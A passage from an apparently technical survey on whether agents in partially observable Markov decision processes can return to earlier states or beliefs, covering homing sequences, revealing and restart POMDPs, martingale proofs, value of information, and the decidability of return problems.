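A synchronizing word has to work without feedback. If actions also produce outputs, the agent can use a homing sequence, a sequence of actions whose outputs always reveal the final state, though that state may depend on the starting state. Looking at the coin is a homing sequence with one action, but no sequence of turns and looks fixed in advance can guarantee that the coin ends on a particular face.

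Suppose that b now clicks whenever it moves the ring from state 3 to state 0. The sequence b a b a b is then a homing sequence:

| Former state | Click | Final state | Actions that restore the former state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2 | a a |
| 1 | At the third b | 0 | a |
| 2 | At the second b | 1 | a |
| 3 | At the first b | 2 | a |

This takes five actions instead of nine. The clicks also reveal the former state, so the agent has a known return to it even though it started without knowing its state. Action b still merges states 3 and 0, but the click preserves the information that the merger would otherwise destroy.

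Not every homing sequence does this. If a sensor reports only the state after each action, a single b is a homing sequence, because the agent sees the current state. But if the sensor reports 0, the former state could have been 0 or 3, so a known return is not guaranteed.

Berlinkov and colleagues study systems in which some actions are impossible in some states. An observer who sees an action succeed can rule out the states where it is impossible, so the observer gets feedback without any explicit output. In one example with six states, q₁ to q₆, the system must be in q₂ after reading b a b, because the last b is impossible in the other states that remain. It could have started in either q₁ or q₄, so the observer knows the current state but not the initial one. Berlinkov and colleagues also show that, if every state can lead to every other, such impossible actions do not substantially shorten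 the reset word in the worst case.

### Why reversible actions cannot remove ignorance

A permutation is a deterministic action that never takes two different states to the same state. If every action is a permutation and there are at least two states, no synchronizing word exists. A permutation takes n different states to n different states, so any sequence of permutations does too, and the support can never shrink from n states to one.

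The same is true of any smaller support. If a permutation moves state s to s′, the new probability of s′ is the old probability of s, so the agent keeps the same list of probabilities and only attaches them to different states. An agent that is 70% sure of the coin's face will still be 70% sure after any number of turns.

Randomness does not help here if, for every state s′, the probabilities of moving to s′ from each possible starting state add up to 1, as they do for a fair shake of the coin. Without an observation, the new probability of s′ is then a weighted average of the old probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and an agent that was unsure of the state remains unsure.

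Permutations are also exactly the deterministic actions that an agent can undo without knowing the state. If the agent repeats a permutation enough times, every state returns to its starting point simultaneously, as it does after four moves round the ring. If an action merges two states, no single sequence can undo it for both. (A later section covers planning tests for such uniform reverse plans.) So in a deterministic world without observations, an agent that starts out completely ignorant of its state and can still undo every action can never find out where it is.

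The converse fails, because merging some states may not reduce uncertainty enough. Chadha's second example is the code with the codewords aa, ab, ba and bb. The decoder has three states: between codewords, after a first a, and after a first b. Any next letter completes a codeword from either of the last two states, so it merges them. But every codeword has two letters, so a decoder that starts one letter out of step never gets back in step.

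### The cost of not knowing

An agent that can never learn the state may receive less reward indefinitely than one that knows it. Suppose a coin turns over in every round, and the agent then guesses which face is up. A correct guess gives a reward of 1 and a wrong guess gives 0, but the agent never sees its rewards. Both faces keep coming up, so the hidden states communicate, meaning that each can lead to the other.

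An agent that knows the starting face can work out every later face and earns 1 per round. An agent that starts at p = 1/2 stays there, so each guess is right with probability 1/2 and it earns an average of 1/2 per round. In general, the best possible average is the larger of p and 1 − p. The agent's initial ignorance permanently lowers its average reward, even though every hidden state remains reachable.

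*Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019) contains a general form of this calculation. In its proof, the possible histories fall into groups that never mix, and the long-run value is a weighted sum of the groups' values, with weights fixed by the initial belief. For the coin, the groups are "it started on heads" and "it started on tails". Guessing as if it had started on heads earns 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, for an average of p.

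This seems to contradict a claim in the literature on learning in POMDPs. *Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Known Observation Model in Average-Reward Setting* (2024) and *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) both rely on a result they attribute to Bertsekas (1995). According to this result, the best average reward does not depend on the initial belief if the hidden states are weakly communicating, which means that all the states the system can keep visiting can lead to one another.

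Both papers also assume that the reward is a function of the observation, so the agent always sees its reward. This assumption excludes the coin game, which would otherwise be a counterexample. If the agent saw its rewards in that game, its first guess would reveal the face, and it could earn 1 in every later round.

There is a rough argument for why visible rewards help more generally. An agent that doesn't know the state can act at random for a while and may reach the most favourable state. It then follows the plan that would be best from there. If it receives too little reward over a long period, it infers that it probably hadn't reached that state and tries again. The agent has to see its rewards to do this, because otherwise it would never know when to try again.

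Another way to make the starting belief irrelevant is to assume that the influence of the starting state fades over time. Păun's work on products of transition matrices measures this fading with the Dobrushin coefficient. For each pair of starting states, we take the smaller of the two probabilities of arriving at each state and add these up. The coefficient is the lowest total over all pairs. It is 1 for a synchronizing word, which makes the starting state irrelevant at once, and 0 for an exact turn of the coin, which preserves every difference between starting states.

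Suppose the turn fails with probability 0.1. The coefficient is then 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and each turn shrinks the difference between two beliefs by 20%. An agent that knew the starting face guesses correctly with probability 0.9 after one turn, 0.82 after two and 0.756 after three, and its long-run average falls to 1/2. The initial belief no longer matters in the long run, but only because an agent that knew the starting face eventually does no better than one that didn't.

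*Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2026) uses an assumption of this type, called geometric ergodicity, to study long-run average costs. Under this assumption, the distribution of the unobserved state approaches a fixed limit exponentially fast. The unreliable turn satisfies it, but the exact turn does not, because a coin known to show heads then alternates between heads and tails forever.

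### Revealing POMDPs

An agent can avoid these problems if it occasionally finds out which state it is in. Asadi and colleagues call a POMDP revealing if each state has its own signal, which occurs only in that state, and any action that can lead to the state has a positive probability of both reaching it and giving the agent the signal. The signals may be rare, and the agent may be very unsure of the state between them.

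Suppose that a revealing POMDP has n states, and that it is strongly connected, so that each state can lead to every other. If the agent knows the state s before it acts, every action has an almost sure known return. The agent can use a simple policy:

1. It takes any action until it receives an announcement.
2. It then follows a shortest route back to s for as long as each step goes as planned and the next state is announced.
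3. If anything else happens, it starts again.

Let q be the smallest positive probability with which any action leads from one state to another and the new state is announced. The first announcement comes at the next step with probability at least q. The route from the announced state to s has at most n − 1 steps, and each succeeds and is announced with probability at least q. So from any state, the agent knowingly reaches s within n steps with probability at least qⁿ. The probability that k such attempts in a row all fail is at most (1 − qⁿ)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows.

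The argument uses the same idea as the "stopping" policies of Asadi and colleagues, which have at least a fixed chance of making the agent certain, within a fixed number of steps, that it is in a suitable state. It also gives an upper bound of n/qⁿ on the expected time to return. This bound is finite but can be enormous, so an almost sure return may come too late to be useful.

In the coin example, an agent can quickly get back to knowing that the coin shows heads if a small window in the box reveals the face after each action with probability 0.1. Starting from that knowledge, the agent shakes the box, then turns the coin until it sees the face. It first sees the face after ten actions on average, including the shake. Half the time the face is heads and the agent is done, and otherwise it needs one more turn, so the average is 10.5 actions. In the guessing game, the same window would let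 an agent that starts at p = 1/2 earn 1 per round once it has seen the face.

The result requires the agent to know the starting state. If the ring's state is announced one time in ten, an agent that believes "0 or 3" and takes b still cannot recover the state it was in before, because every later announcement gives only the current state. A revealing POMDP guarantees a way back only to the last state that the agent knew.

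Under any policy, even one not aimed at returning, the agent almost surely receives infinitely many of these announcements. There are only n certain beliefs, so at least one must recur infinitely often, although the policy determines which.

Avrachenkov, Dhiman and Kavitha (2025) proved a stronger result for policies that maximise reward. As Asadi and colleagues summarise it, a strongly connected revealing POMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current belief. Under this policy, the agent reaches a positive recurrent class of beliefs in finite time, after which it keeps returning to each belief in the class, with a finite average time between returns. This does not make every belief recoverable, as the earlier example of looking at the coin from p = 0.7 shows.

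*Intermittently Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies a closely related case where the agent's belief depends only on the last state it received and the actions it has taken since. If every state report arrives with the same positive probability, such a model is a revealing POMDP.

### Restarting the system

In the restart POMDPs of Avrachenkov and colleagues, the agent can either leave the system alone, in which case the state changes unobserved, or restart it. A restart draws a new state from a fixed distribution ν and shows it to the agent. The agent can therefore find out the state whenever it wants, but this is not a revealing POMDP in the strict sense, since leaving the system alone never reveals the state.

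Suppose the agent knows the state is x and a restart produces x with probability ν(x) > 0. The agent can knowingly return to x by restarting until x comes up, which takes 1/ν(x) restarts on average. If ν(x) = 0, it may never knowingly return, because the system could reach x only while unobserved.

Uncertain beliefs are recoverable too. Avrachenkov and colleagues show that the belief depends only on the state x that the agent last saw and the number of steps k since then. The agent can therefore regain the belief exactly by restarting until x comes up and then leaving the system alone for k steps. The hidden state may still differ from what it was when the agent previously held that belief.

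Restarting usually has a cost, so it can be better for the agent to remain uncertain about the state for a while. Avrachenkov and colleagues prove that if the expected running cost never falls while the system is left alone, some optimal policy restarts once the time since the last observation reaches a threshold that depends on the state last seen. Suppose a machine breaks with probability 0.1 per step, a broken machine costs 1 per step, and a restart costs an extra 1 and always produces a working machine. Restarting after four unobserved steps gives the lowest average cost, about 0.381 per step, compared with 0.390 after three and 0.386 after five. The probability that the machine still works at the time of the restart is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

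## Proofs about information that cannot be given up

A shake or a restart can restore an uncertain belief by randomizing the hidden state. Without such a source of randomness, an agent usually cannot get rid of what it has learned. Two short proofs establish this for a large class of POMDPs, one for which states the agent considers possible and the other for their probabilities.

### A support that never grows

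Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The next state may still be random when the agent acts, as long as the observation settles which one occurred. Shaking the coin under a glass lid meets this condition, but shaking it under an opaque lid does not, because the agent observes nothing and the coin could have landed on either face.

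In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the belief support never grows. After any action and observation, each state in the old support either drops out because it could not have produced the observation, or leads to exactly one state in the new support. Every state in the new support comes from at least one state in the old one, so the new support cannot be larger.

Once the agent knows the state, it therefore continues to know it. More generally, for any number k, the beliefs under which at most k states are possible form a trap in the belief MDP. Once an observation rules out even one state, no policy can return the agent to its earlier belief.

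The class is broad. Fijalkow and colleagues show that it contains every ordinary MDP, every problem in which the agent sees its state but doesn't know which of several fixed MDPs it is in, and the tiger problem if opening a door ends the game. (For this class, unlike for POMDPs in general, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target.)

### Deterministic POMDPs

The simplest members of the class are deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state and action determine the next state and the observation. All the uncertainty comes from the starting state. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) lists several examples, including finding a counterfeit coin with a balance, diagnosing a fault with yes-or-no tests, and the game of Mastermind, where a player guesses a secret word and learns how close each guess was.

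Mastermind with four-letter words and a six-letter alphabet has 1,296 possible words. If the player guesses AAAA, the answer leaves 625, 500, 150, 20 or 1 of them, depending on how many letters match, and these numbers add up to 1,296. Bonet proves that, in general, the supports that could result from an action, one for each possible observation, together contain no more states than the support before the action.

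It follows that if an agent in a deterministic POMDP can return to an earlier belief at all, it can do so with probability 1. To return, the agent must keep the support at its original size at every step. If an observation leaves the size unchanged, every state in the support produces that observation, so no other observation was possible at that step. If there is no way back, the probability of return is 0 under every policy, as it is for an agent that looks at the coin from p = 1/2 and can afterwards only turn it or look again.

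A deterministic POMDP also has only finitely many reachable beliefs. Bonet credits Michael Littman with an upper bound of (1 + n)ⁿ for n hidden states. The bound holds because, for each starting state, the agent either has ruled it out or knows which of the n states it would have become. For a coin that the agent can turn and look at, the bound is 9, but an agent that starts at p = 0.7 can hold only four beliefs: 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 1.

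### Learning about something that never changes

If observations are noisy, an agent can learn without ruling anything out. The alarm described earlier rings half the time if there is a fault and never otherwise. An agent that starts with a probability of 1/2 for a fault lowers it to 1/3 after one silence, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three. Both states remain possible, but the agent never regains its starting belief, because silence only lowers the probability and a ring raises it to 1.

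The probabilities need a proof of their own. Suppose that some part of the hidden state, θ, never changes. It could be the side the tiger is on, or which of several maps is correct. Let b(θ) be the agent's probability for each value, and let L(o | θ) be the probability of observing o next if that value is the true one. Bayes' rule gives the new probability b′(θ) = b(θ) · L(o | θ) / η(o), where η(o) is the overall probability of o. Before the agent sees the observation, the expected value of the new probability is

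Σₒ η(o) · b(θ) · L(o | θ) / η(o) = b(θ) · Σₒ L(o | θ) = b(θ).

The agent's belief about θ must be a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. If the agent expected its confidence to rise, it would already have reason to be more confident.

This alone does not rule out a return, since a belief that always came back to b would also have the right average. The proof needs a measure of how concentrated a belief is, such as the sum of squares Q(b) = Σ b(θ)². It equals 1 if the agent is certain and 1/n if the agent considers n values equally likely. Q is strictly convex, so its average over several different beliefs is higher than its value at their average. One observation increases the expected value of Q by the sum of the variances of the new probabilities b′(θ).

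Call an observation informative if it can change the belief about θ. After an informative observation, no policy has an almost sure belief return:

1. Informative observations have positive variance, so the expected value of Q just afterwards is Q(b) + v, for some v > 0.
2. Later observations can raise the expected value of Q or leave it alone, but never lower it. Because Q is bounded, this remains true if the agent decides when to stop on the basis of what it has seen.
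3. If the agent were sure to stop with belief b, the value of Q would then be exactly Q(b), which is less than Q(b) + v. This is a contradiction.

The same steps limit the probability r of a return. Since Q is never more than 1, the average r · Q(b) + (1 − r) · 1 must be at least Q(b) + v, so r is at most 1 − v/(1 − Q(b)). Other convex functions would work equally well. Fijalkow and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Krishnendu Chatterjee and others that when an agent doesn't know which of several fixed MDPs it is in, the entropy of its belief (a standard measure of uncertainty) never increases in expectation.

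The proof extends to every posterior-deterministic POMDP if we compute Q over the hidden states themselves. Apart from the effect of the observation, an action can only move probabilities to other states or merge them. Moving them does not change the sum of squares, but merging raises it, since (x + y)² is larger than x² + y² if x and y are positive. An action can therefore have an almost sure belief return only if its observation carries no information about which of the possible states the world was in and the action merges none of them. This explains why neither the look at the coin nor the merging action b on the four-state ring has such a return. The argument does not cover an opaque shake, because the shake spreads one state over two, which lowers Q from 1 to 1/2 if the agent knew the face.

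Fijalkow and colleagues also describe an agent that stays within a set of supports where it can always get from any support to any other. No two possible states merge there. If the observations never distinguish between the possible states, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, all with the same list of probabilities attached to different states. It can regain each of these beliefs almost surely, just as repeating a permutation eventually undoes it. If some observations do distinguish between states, an agent that acts at random for long enough can learn, with any confidence short of certainty, everything that such observations can reveal.

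### Unlearning by contrary evidence

In the tiger problem, the first roar moves an agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.85. If the agent keeps listening, its belief returns to 0.5 with probability r = 0.30. The martingale property gives r without the random-walk formula used earlier.

The belief cannot fall below 1/2 without first equalling it, so if it never gets back there, the accumulating roars make it approach 1. The average of these two outcomes must equal the present belief:

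r · 0.5 + (1 − r) · 1 = 0.85, so r = 0.30.

No policy or sensor could improve on this while the tiger stays where it is. A belief cannot exceed 1, so any higher chance of returning to 1/2 would pull the average belief below 0.85. Contrary evidence can therefore undo what the agent has learned, but the agent cannot guarantee that it will.

Returning to a belief of 1/2 also becomes less likely as the agent learns more. After two roars from the left, the belief is about 0.97 and the chance of ever returning to 1/2 is 0.06. If the belief returns to 1/2 after a single roar, it does so at the next listen 85% of the time, so an agent that does not lose its new confidence quickly will probably keep it.

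The figure of 0.30 does not depend on the starting belief. An agent that starts at 0.7 hears a roar from the left with probability 0.64, which raises its belief to 0.93 and leaves a 23% chance of return. It hears one from the right with probability 0.36, which lowers its belief to 0.29 and leaves a 42% chance. The total is again 0.30. For any fixed fact with two possible values, the chance of a belief return after one observation is at most

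Σₒ min(L(o | left), L(o | right)),

which is 0.15 + 0.15 here. This is the Dobrushin coefficient described earlier, applied to observations instead of transitions. It is 0 for a perfect sensor and 1 for a useless one.

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) studies an agent that sees its state but doesn't know which of several fixed environments it is in. Some actions have different outcome probabilities in different environments. The paper proves that if the agent takes enough of these actions, under any strategy, its belief in at least one wrong environment will, with high probability, have dropped close to 0 at some point. The proof tracks the ratio between the agent's beliefs in the true environment and a false one.

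### Counts that never recur

Contrary evidence can cancel out in the tiger problem because there are only two possibilities. An agent that must learn unknown probabilities has a continuum of possibilities, so even contrary evidence cannot return it to an earlier belief.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the usual model, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the agent sees the physical state but does not know the transition probabilities. The physical state and the agent's current belief about those probabilities together form a hyperstate. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) explains that in the classic version, the belief is a Dirichlet distribution, described completely by one count for each combination of a state, an action and a next state. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and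 Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls these parameters a memory of past experiences.

Every step adds 1 to one of the counts and nothing subtracts from them, so their total always increases and no hyperstate can occur twice. The physical state may recur any number of times, but every action is irreversible if reversing it means returning to the same hyperstate.

For example, suppose a coin has an unknown bias and the agent starts with a count of 1 for heads and 1 for tails, which makes every bias equally likely. After one head and one tail, the counts are 2 and 2. The agent again predicts heads with probability 1/2, but it now considers extreme biases less likely. The variance of its belief about the bias has fallen from 1/12 to 1/20, and no future toss can restore the original counts.

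An agent listening for the tiger could also count the roars from each side, and these counts would never recur either. Its belief can recur because it depends only on the difference between the counts. Whether an action is considered irreversible can therefore depend on how much of the agent's history its representation preserves.

After n observations, one more changes a predicted probability by less than 1/(n + 1), so each new observation leaves an experienced agent close to its previous belief. These small changes can still add up, as with the approximate returns discussed earlier.

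### How random change destroys information

Unlike information about a fixed fact, information about a changing state goes out of date. If the tiger sometimes switches doors while the agent waits without listening, the agent's belief fades towards 1/2, as it did with the unreliable turn of the coin, but never reaches it exactly.

*Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) studies blind agents that cannot avoid this loss. The paper calls a process ergodic if every sufficiently long sequence of actions makes the current state almost independent of the starting state. Equivalently, the Dobrushin coefficient of the whole sequence must approach 1 as the sequence grows, whichever actions it contains. This holds if every sequence of some fixed length has a coefficient above 0, because each further block of that length then shrinks the starting state's remaining influence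 by at least a constant factor.

The coin in the opaque box is not ergodic, because an agent that makes only exact turns keeps its information. A little unavoidable randomness makes it ergodic. If the hidden state has a 1% chance of being redrawn uniformly at random at each step, the starting state's influence falls below 1% after 459 steps under any policy.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the best long-run average reward in an ergodic process does not depend on the initial belief. The agent need not return to that belief, however. Two agents that start with different beliefs and take the same actions end up with nearly the same belief, which need not resemble either of the original ones. In the moving-tiger problem, for example, if an agent assigns "left" a probability of 0.7 and then waits, its belief drifts towards 1/2.

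Chatterjee and colleagues explain that their method doesn't carry over directly to POMDPs, because a blind agent's belief follows a single path for each sequence of actions, whereas random observations can send similar beliefs along different paths. Even the same observation can push two beliefs further apart. If one agent gives "left" a probability of 0.03 and another gives it 0.15, a roar from the left raises these to 0.15 and 0.50, widening the gap from 12 percentage points to 35.

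McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, give a condition under which such gaps nevertheless shrink on average. A filter is a procedure that updates a belief step by step. If it starts from the wrong belief, its results will be wrong at first, and filter stability means that they merge with the correct ones as observations accumulate. With κ_P for the Dobrushin coefficient of the transitions and κ_Φ for that of the observations, the condition is

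(1 − κ_P) · (2 − κ_Φ) < 1.

For the tiger's roars, κ_Φ = 0.30. If the tiger switches doors with probability 0.25 per step, κ_P = 0.5 and the product is 0.85, so the expected gap shrinks by at least 15% per step. The condition holds for any switching probability between about 0.21 and 0.5, but fails if the tiger never moves.

However, the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Two agents that listen to a motionless tiger will also come to agree, provided that neither has ruled out the tiger's door, because both learn where the tiger is. The effect of the starting belief can therefore fade either because old information has become useless, which is a loss of information, or because new information has outweighed it, which is not.

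These guarantees weaken if the agent's model is wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses the stricter condition (1 − κ_P) · (4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1 to cover model errors that recur at every step. The tiger that switches with probability 0.25 no longer meets the condition, since the product is 1.55. It would have to switch with probability at least about 0.34.

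*Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) shows that if the influence of the starting belief fades fast enough, an agent can do nearly as well with a recent window of actions and observations as with the full history. A recent window can fail badly when the relevant fact never changes. In *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) construct a problem in which the first signal helps show which of two subsystems the agent has entered. The subsystems require different behaviour, but they can produce the same actions and signals for arbitrarily long periods. An agent with a suitable memory can earn an average reward of 5/6, whereas one that remembers only a fixed number of recent steps can earn at most 1/2.

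### The case for ignoring belief irreversibility

This example suggests an objection to treating belief return as a safety property. Retaining information seems to be an advantage, and an agent that learns something it would rather not use can act as if it had not learned it.

The argument can be made exact for a single agent with a correct model, perfect memory and rewards that depend only on states and actions. Any plan has an expected total reward v(s) from each hidden state s, so its expected reward from belief b is Σ b(s) · v(s), which is linear in b. The value V(b) of the best plan is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex.

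Suppose the agent now receives an observation that does not reduce its reward or affect the state. Its new belief equals b on average, so convexity implies that the average of V over the possible new beliefs is at least V(b). The martingale property and convexity, which made a guaranteed return impossible, therefore also show that the agent expects to lose nothing by not returning.

I. J. Good published a well-known form of this argument in 1967. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell had already proved that one source of information is at least as useful as another in every decision problem if and only if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) proves a version for sequences of decisions, in which an agent that plans to use its future observations can expect at least as much reward as one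 that plans as if it would make none.

Wei also puts an upper limit on the value of the information. The expected information gain of an observation is the average reduction in entropy it brings. In the special case of one later decision worth between 0 and 1, the benefit is at most √(2I), where I is the expected gain in nats (the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms). Losing an observation that barely changes a belief may therefore do little harm. A first listen for the tiger has I = 0.27, so the bound is 0.74. If the agent then earns 1 for naming the correct door, the actual benefit is 0.35, because its chance of being right rises from 0.50 to 0.85.

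The objection succeeds for this kind of agent. But it depends on each of the assumptions, and an agent can fail to meet them in several ways.

### When learning does harm

Sensing often changes the state, which can leave the agent worse off. Suppose an agent has one match, which works with probability 0.9, and will need a flame tomorrow. Striking the match today shows whether it works but uses it up, so the chance of having a flame tomorrow falls from 0.9 to 0. Wei's result does not cover this choice, because it compares two ways of planning in the same environment, where each action has the same physical consequences under both. The harm is an ordinary loss of a hidden state, and a test of whether the agent can return to the earlier state would detect it.

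Other agents may respond to what an agent knows. Suppose hail will destroy one of two farmers' crops, with equal probability, and the surviving crop is worth 100. The farmers can agree beforehand to share it, so that each gets 50. If both value an amount x at √x, sharing gives each a value of about 7.1. Suppose instead that a perfect forecast reaches both farmers before they sign. The farmer whose crop will survive refuses to share, and each farmer's expected value, judged before the forecast, falls to 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5. Jack Hirshleifer analysed this effect in 1971. Neither farmer can avoid the loss by privately ignoring the forecast, since the other will still act on it.

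Some goals concern beliefs directly. In a blinded medical trial, for example, the person who assesses the patients must not know which of them received the drug. Suppose an assessor starts at 50–50 about a patient, then notices a side effect that points to the correct group 85% of the time. The patient's group is fixed, so the tiger calculation applies, and further evidence about the group can return the assessor to 50–50 with probability at most 0.30. The organisers can replace the assessor, but they cannot reliably blind the same one again. Privacy is similar, because deleting a copied medical record restores the storage device to its earlier state but does not change what the reader believes.

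For goals like these, the reward is no longer linear in the belief, and the convexity argument can fail. Wei studies a case from active inference, a theory in which agents seek both preferred observations and information. If the reward includes expected information gain, the reward becomes concave in the belief, and Wei notes that pursuing information may distract the agent from its task.

In the coin example, suppose an agent's reward equals its information gain. Its first look from p = 1/2 earns 0.69, and looking again earns nothing. But if it shakes the box, its belief returns to p = 1/2, and the next look earns another 0.69. Belief return is easy here, and the problem is that the agent has a reason to pursue it, repeatedly destroying information in order to acquire it again.

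Finally, new information can leave an agent worse off if it reasons imperfectly. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for opening the correct door, −9 for opening the tiger's door, and 0 for walking away. Opening a door is then worthwhile only if the agent is more than 90% sure that it is safe. Without listening, the agent is at 50–50, so it walks away and gets 0. If it listens, hears one roar, and mistakes the echo for a second, independent roar, its belief that the other door is safe rises to 0.97 when it should be 0.85. It therefore opens that door, for a true expected reward of 0.85 · 1 − 0.15 · 9 = −0.5.

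## What algorithms can and cannot decide

The examples so far are small enough to classify by hand. For a larger POMDP, we need an algorithm to determine whether the agent can get back, and how hard that is depends on the exact question.

### Three questions about return

Asadi and colleagues describe a blind four-state problem that we can read as a problem about return. The states are home, away, ready and lost. Any action takes the agent from home to away. Waiting moves it from away to ready with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing. Committing takes it from ready to home, but from away to lost, which it can never leave.

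If the agent waits n times and then commits, it gets home with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 0.999 for ten waits. No policy achieves probability 1, because the agent might still be away whenever it commits, and if it never commits it never gets home. So there are three different questions:

- Almost-sure return: can some policy return with probability 1? Here the answer is no.
- Limit-sure return: can policies return with probability as close to 1 as we like? Here the answer is yes.
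- Best probability: what is the highest probability of return, to within a chosen error? Here it is 1, as a limit that no policy reaches.

The degree of reversibility φ is the supremum, over all policies, of the probability of returning. No policy may attain that supremum, so φ = 1 does not guarantee that any policy returns with certainty. In a finite MDP with visible states, some policy always attains it, so φ = 1 means that some policy returns with certainty.

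The table below gives the answers for different classes of problem. A problem is in EXPTIME if some algorithm solves it in time at most exponential in a polynomial of the size of its input. It is EXPTIME-complete if it is also as hard as any problem in EXPTIME, in which case no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly.

| Problem | Almost-sure | Limit-sure | Best probability, approximately |
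|---|---|---|---|
| State or known return, visible states | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| State or known return, general POMDP | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| State or known return to a known starting state, revealing POMDP | EXPTIME | EXPTIME | EXPTIME |
| State return, posterior-deterministic POMDP | EXPTIME | Not settled by the approximation theorem | Triply exponential time |
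| Belief return to an uncertain belief, general POMDP | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The published results for general POMDPs concern reaching a target, but they also apply to return. We can add a home state from which the action in question leads to the start, and let every target state lead back home. The probability of returning home then equals the probability of reaching the target. If the agent also recognises home on arrival, every state return is a known return, so deciding either kind of return is at least as hard as deciding whether a target can be reached.

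### The belief-support method

Almost-sure return is decidable because it depends only on which states are possible, not on their probabilities. The method works with the finite process whose states are belief supports:

1. Make the target state absorbing, list all the supports, and work out how each action and observation changes them.
2. In each support, allow an action only if every support it might lead to is still on the list.
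3. Delete a support if it contains even one state from which no run of allowed actions, however lucky, reaches the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

From any support that remains, the agent can return almost surely by choosing at random among the allowed actions. Every state in the support has a route of bounded length to the target, so the agent has at least a fixed positive chance of success in each stretch of that length. The method never deletes a support that can occur under a policy that succeeds with probability 1, so it finds every support from which an almost-sure return is possible.

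In the four-state problem, the first round deletes the supports {lost} and {home, lost}, because a lost agent cannot get home. Committing from {away} or {away, ready} could lead to one of these deleted supports, so the second round rules out committing there. The agent can then only wait, which never leads home, so the method deletes {away} and {away, ready} too. The method has then deleted every support that can occur after the agent leaves home.

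Now suppose a light comes on when the agent is ready. Waiting from {away} then leads to {away} or {ready}, and committing from {ready} leads to {home}. The algorithm keeps these supports, and the agent can return almost surely by waiting for the light before it commits. The answer would be the same if each wait succeeded with probability 0.01.

Step 3 must check every state in the support. Junges and colleagues treat the problem as equivalent to almost surely reaching a support of only goal states in the process of supports, but in general this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose the goal in the four-state problem is only to become ready, and there is no light. An agent that keeps waiting almost surely becomes ready, but its support stays at {away, ready} and never shrinks to {ready}. The earlier alarm example shows that the condition is not sufficient, because the process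 of supports almost surely reaches a ring but the POMDP may not. Step 3 avoids that error by deleting {fault, no fault}, since "no fault" has no route to a ring.

The method also handles known return if the target in step 3 is a moment when the support contains only the home state. Each state in a support must then have a route to such a moment. The search still takes exponential time, since a problem with n states has n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs of a support and a state in it.

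A problem with 30 states has more than a billion supports. Junges and colleagues avoid listing them all by using a solver for logical formulas to look for simple policies that lead to supports already known to be safe. This method handles problems with billions of supports, but on its own it can miss some supports from which the agent could succeed.

A known return can itself take exponentially long. *Revelations* includes a POMDP whose support behaves like a binary counter with n digits. Each digit is 1 while a particular state remains possible. The right signal lowers the number by 1, while some wrong signals set every digit back to 1. The agent becomes certain of its state only when the counter reaches 0, so it needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 signals after a reset, or more than a million if n = 20.

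### Returning again and again

We might also want an agent to return infinitely often, or to return eventually and stay. *Revelations* shows with a two-state example that belief supports can give the wrong answer to such questions. We can think of the example as a vase that starts intact, breaks with probability 1/2 at each step and stays broken, while the agent observes nothing.

Suppose the goal is for the vase to be intact at infinitely many steps. This has probability 0, because the vase almost surely breaks. But the agent can never rule out that the vase is still intact, so the support of its belief is {intact, broken} at every step after the start. If we count a support as good when it contains the intact state, we wrongly conclude that the goal is achieved with certainty.

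Requiring every state in the support to be good leads to the opposite error. If a blind agent starts at p = 1/2 and turns the coin at every step, the coin shows heads infinitely often, but the support is always {heads, tails}, so it never counts as good.

An algorithm can decide whether an agent in a POMDP can almost surely revisit a set of states infinitely often, but none can decide, for all POMDPs, whether the agent can almost surely end up staying within a set forever. Baier, Bertrand and Größer proved several undecidability results for goals about infinite behaviour.

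A variant of the four-state problem, similar to another example in *Revelations*, shows why such goals are hard. Suppose someone rescues the agent whenever it gets lost, so it can play endless rounds. The goal is to get home unaided infinitely often but get lost only finitely often. If the agent waits n times in round n, the expected number of times it gets lost is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it almost surely achieves the goal. Any finite-memory policy that keeps committing has at least some fixed chance of getting lost each time, so it gets lost infinitely often. The supports are the same under both policies.

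### Why the best probability is uncomputable

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can compute the best probability of reaching a target in every POMDP. Fijalkow and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no algorithm can even approximate this probability to within 1/3 in every case. This holds when the agent has unlimited time and only probabilistic information about the state.

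A program can compute the best probability of return within any fixed number of steps. As the number of steps grows, this probability never falls, and it approaches the best probability with no step limit. Fijalkow and colleagues note that for any permitted error, some finite number of steps is enough. But no algorithm can compute how many, so the program cannot rule out that a much longer plan would do better.

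The proof turns the question of whether a computer program eventually halts into a question about a POMDP. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer the halting question for every program. Suppose a blind agent's actions spell out a complete record of a program's run, and the environment checks the record for errors. The environment has only finitely many states, so it cannot store the large numbers that may appear in the record and has to compare them probabilistically.

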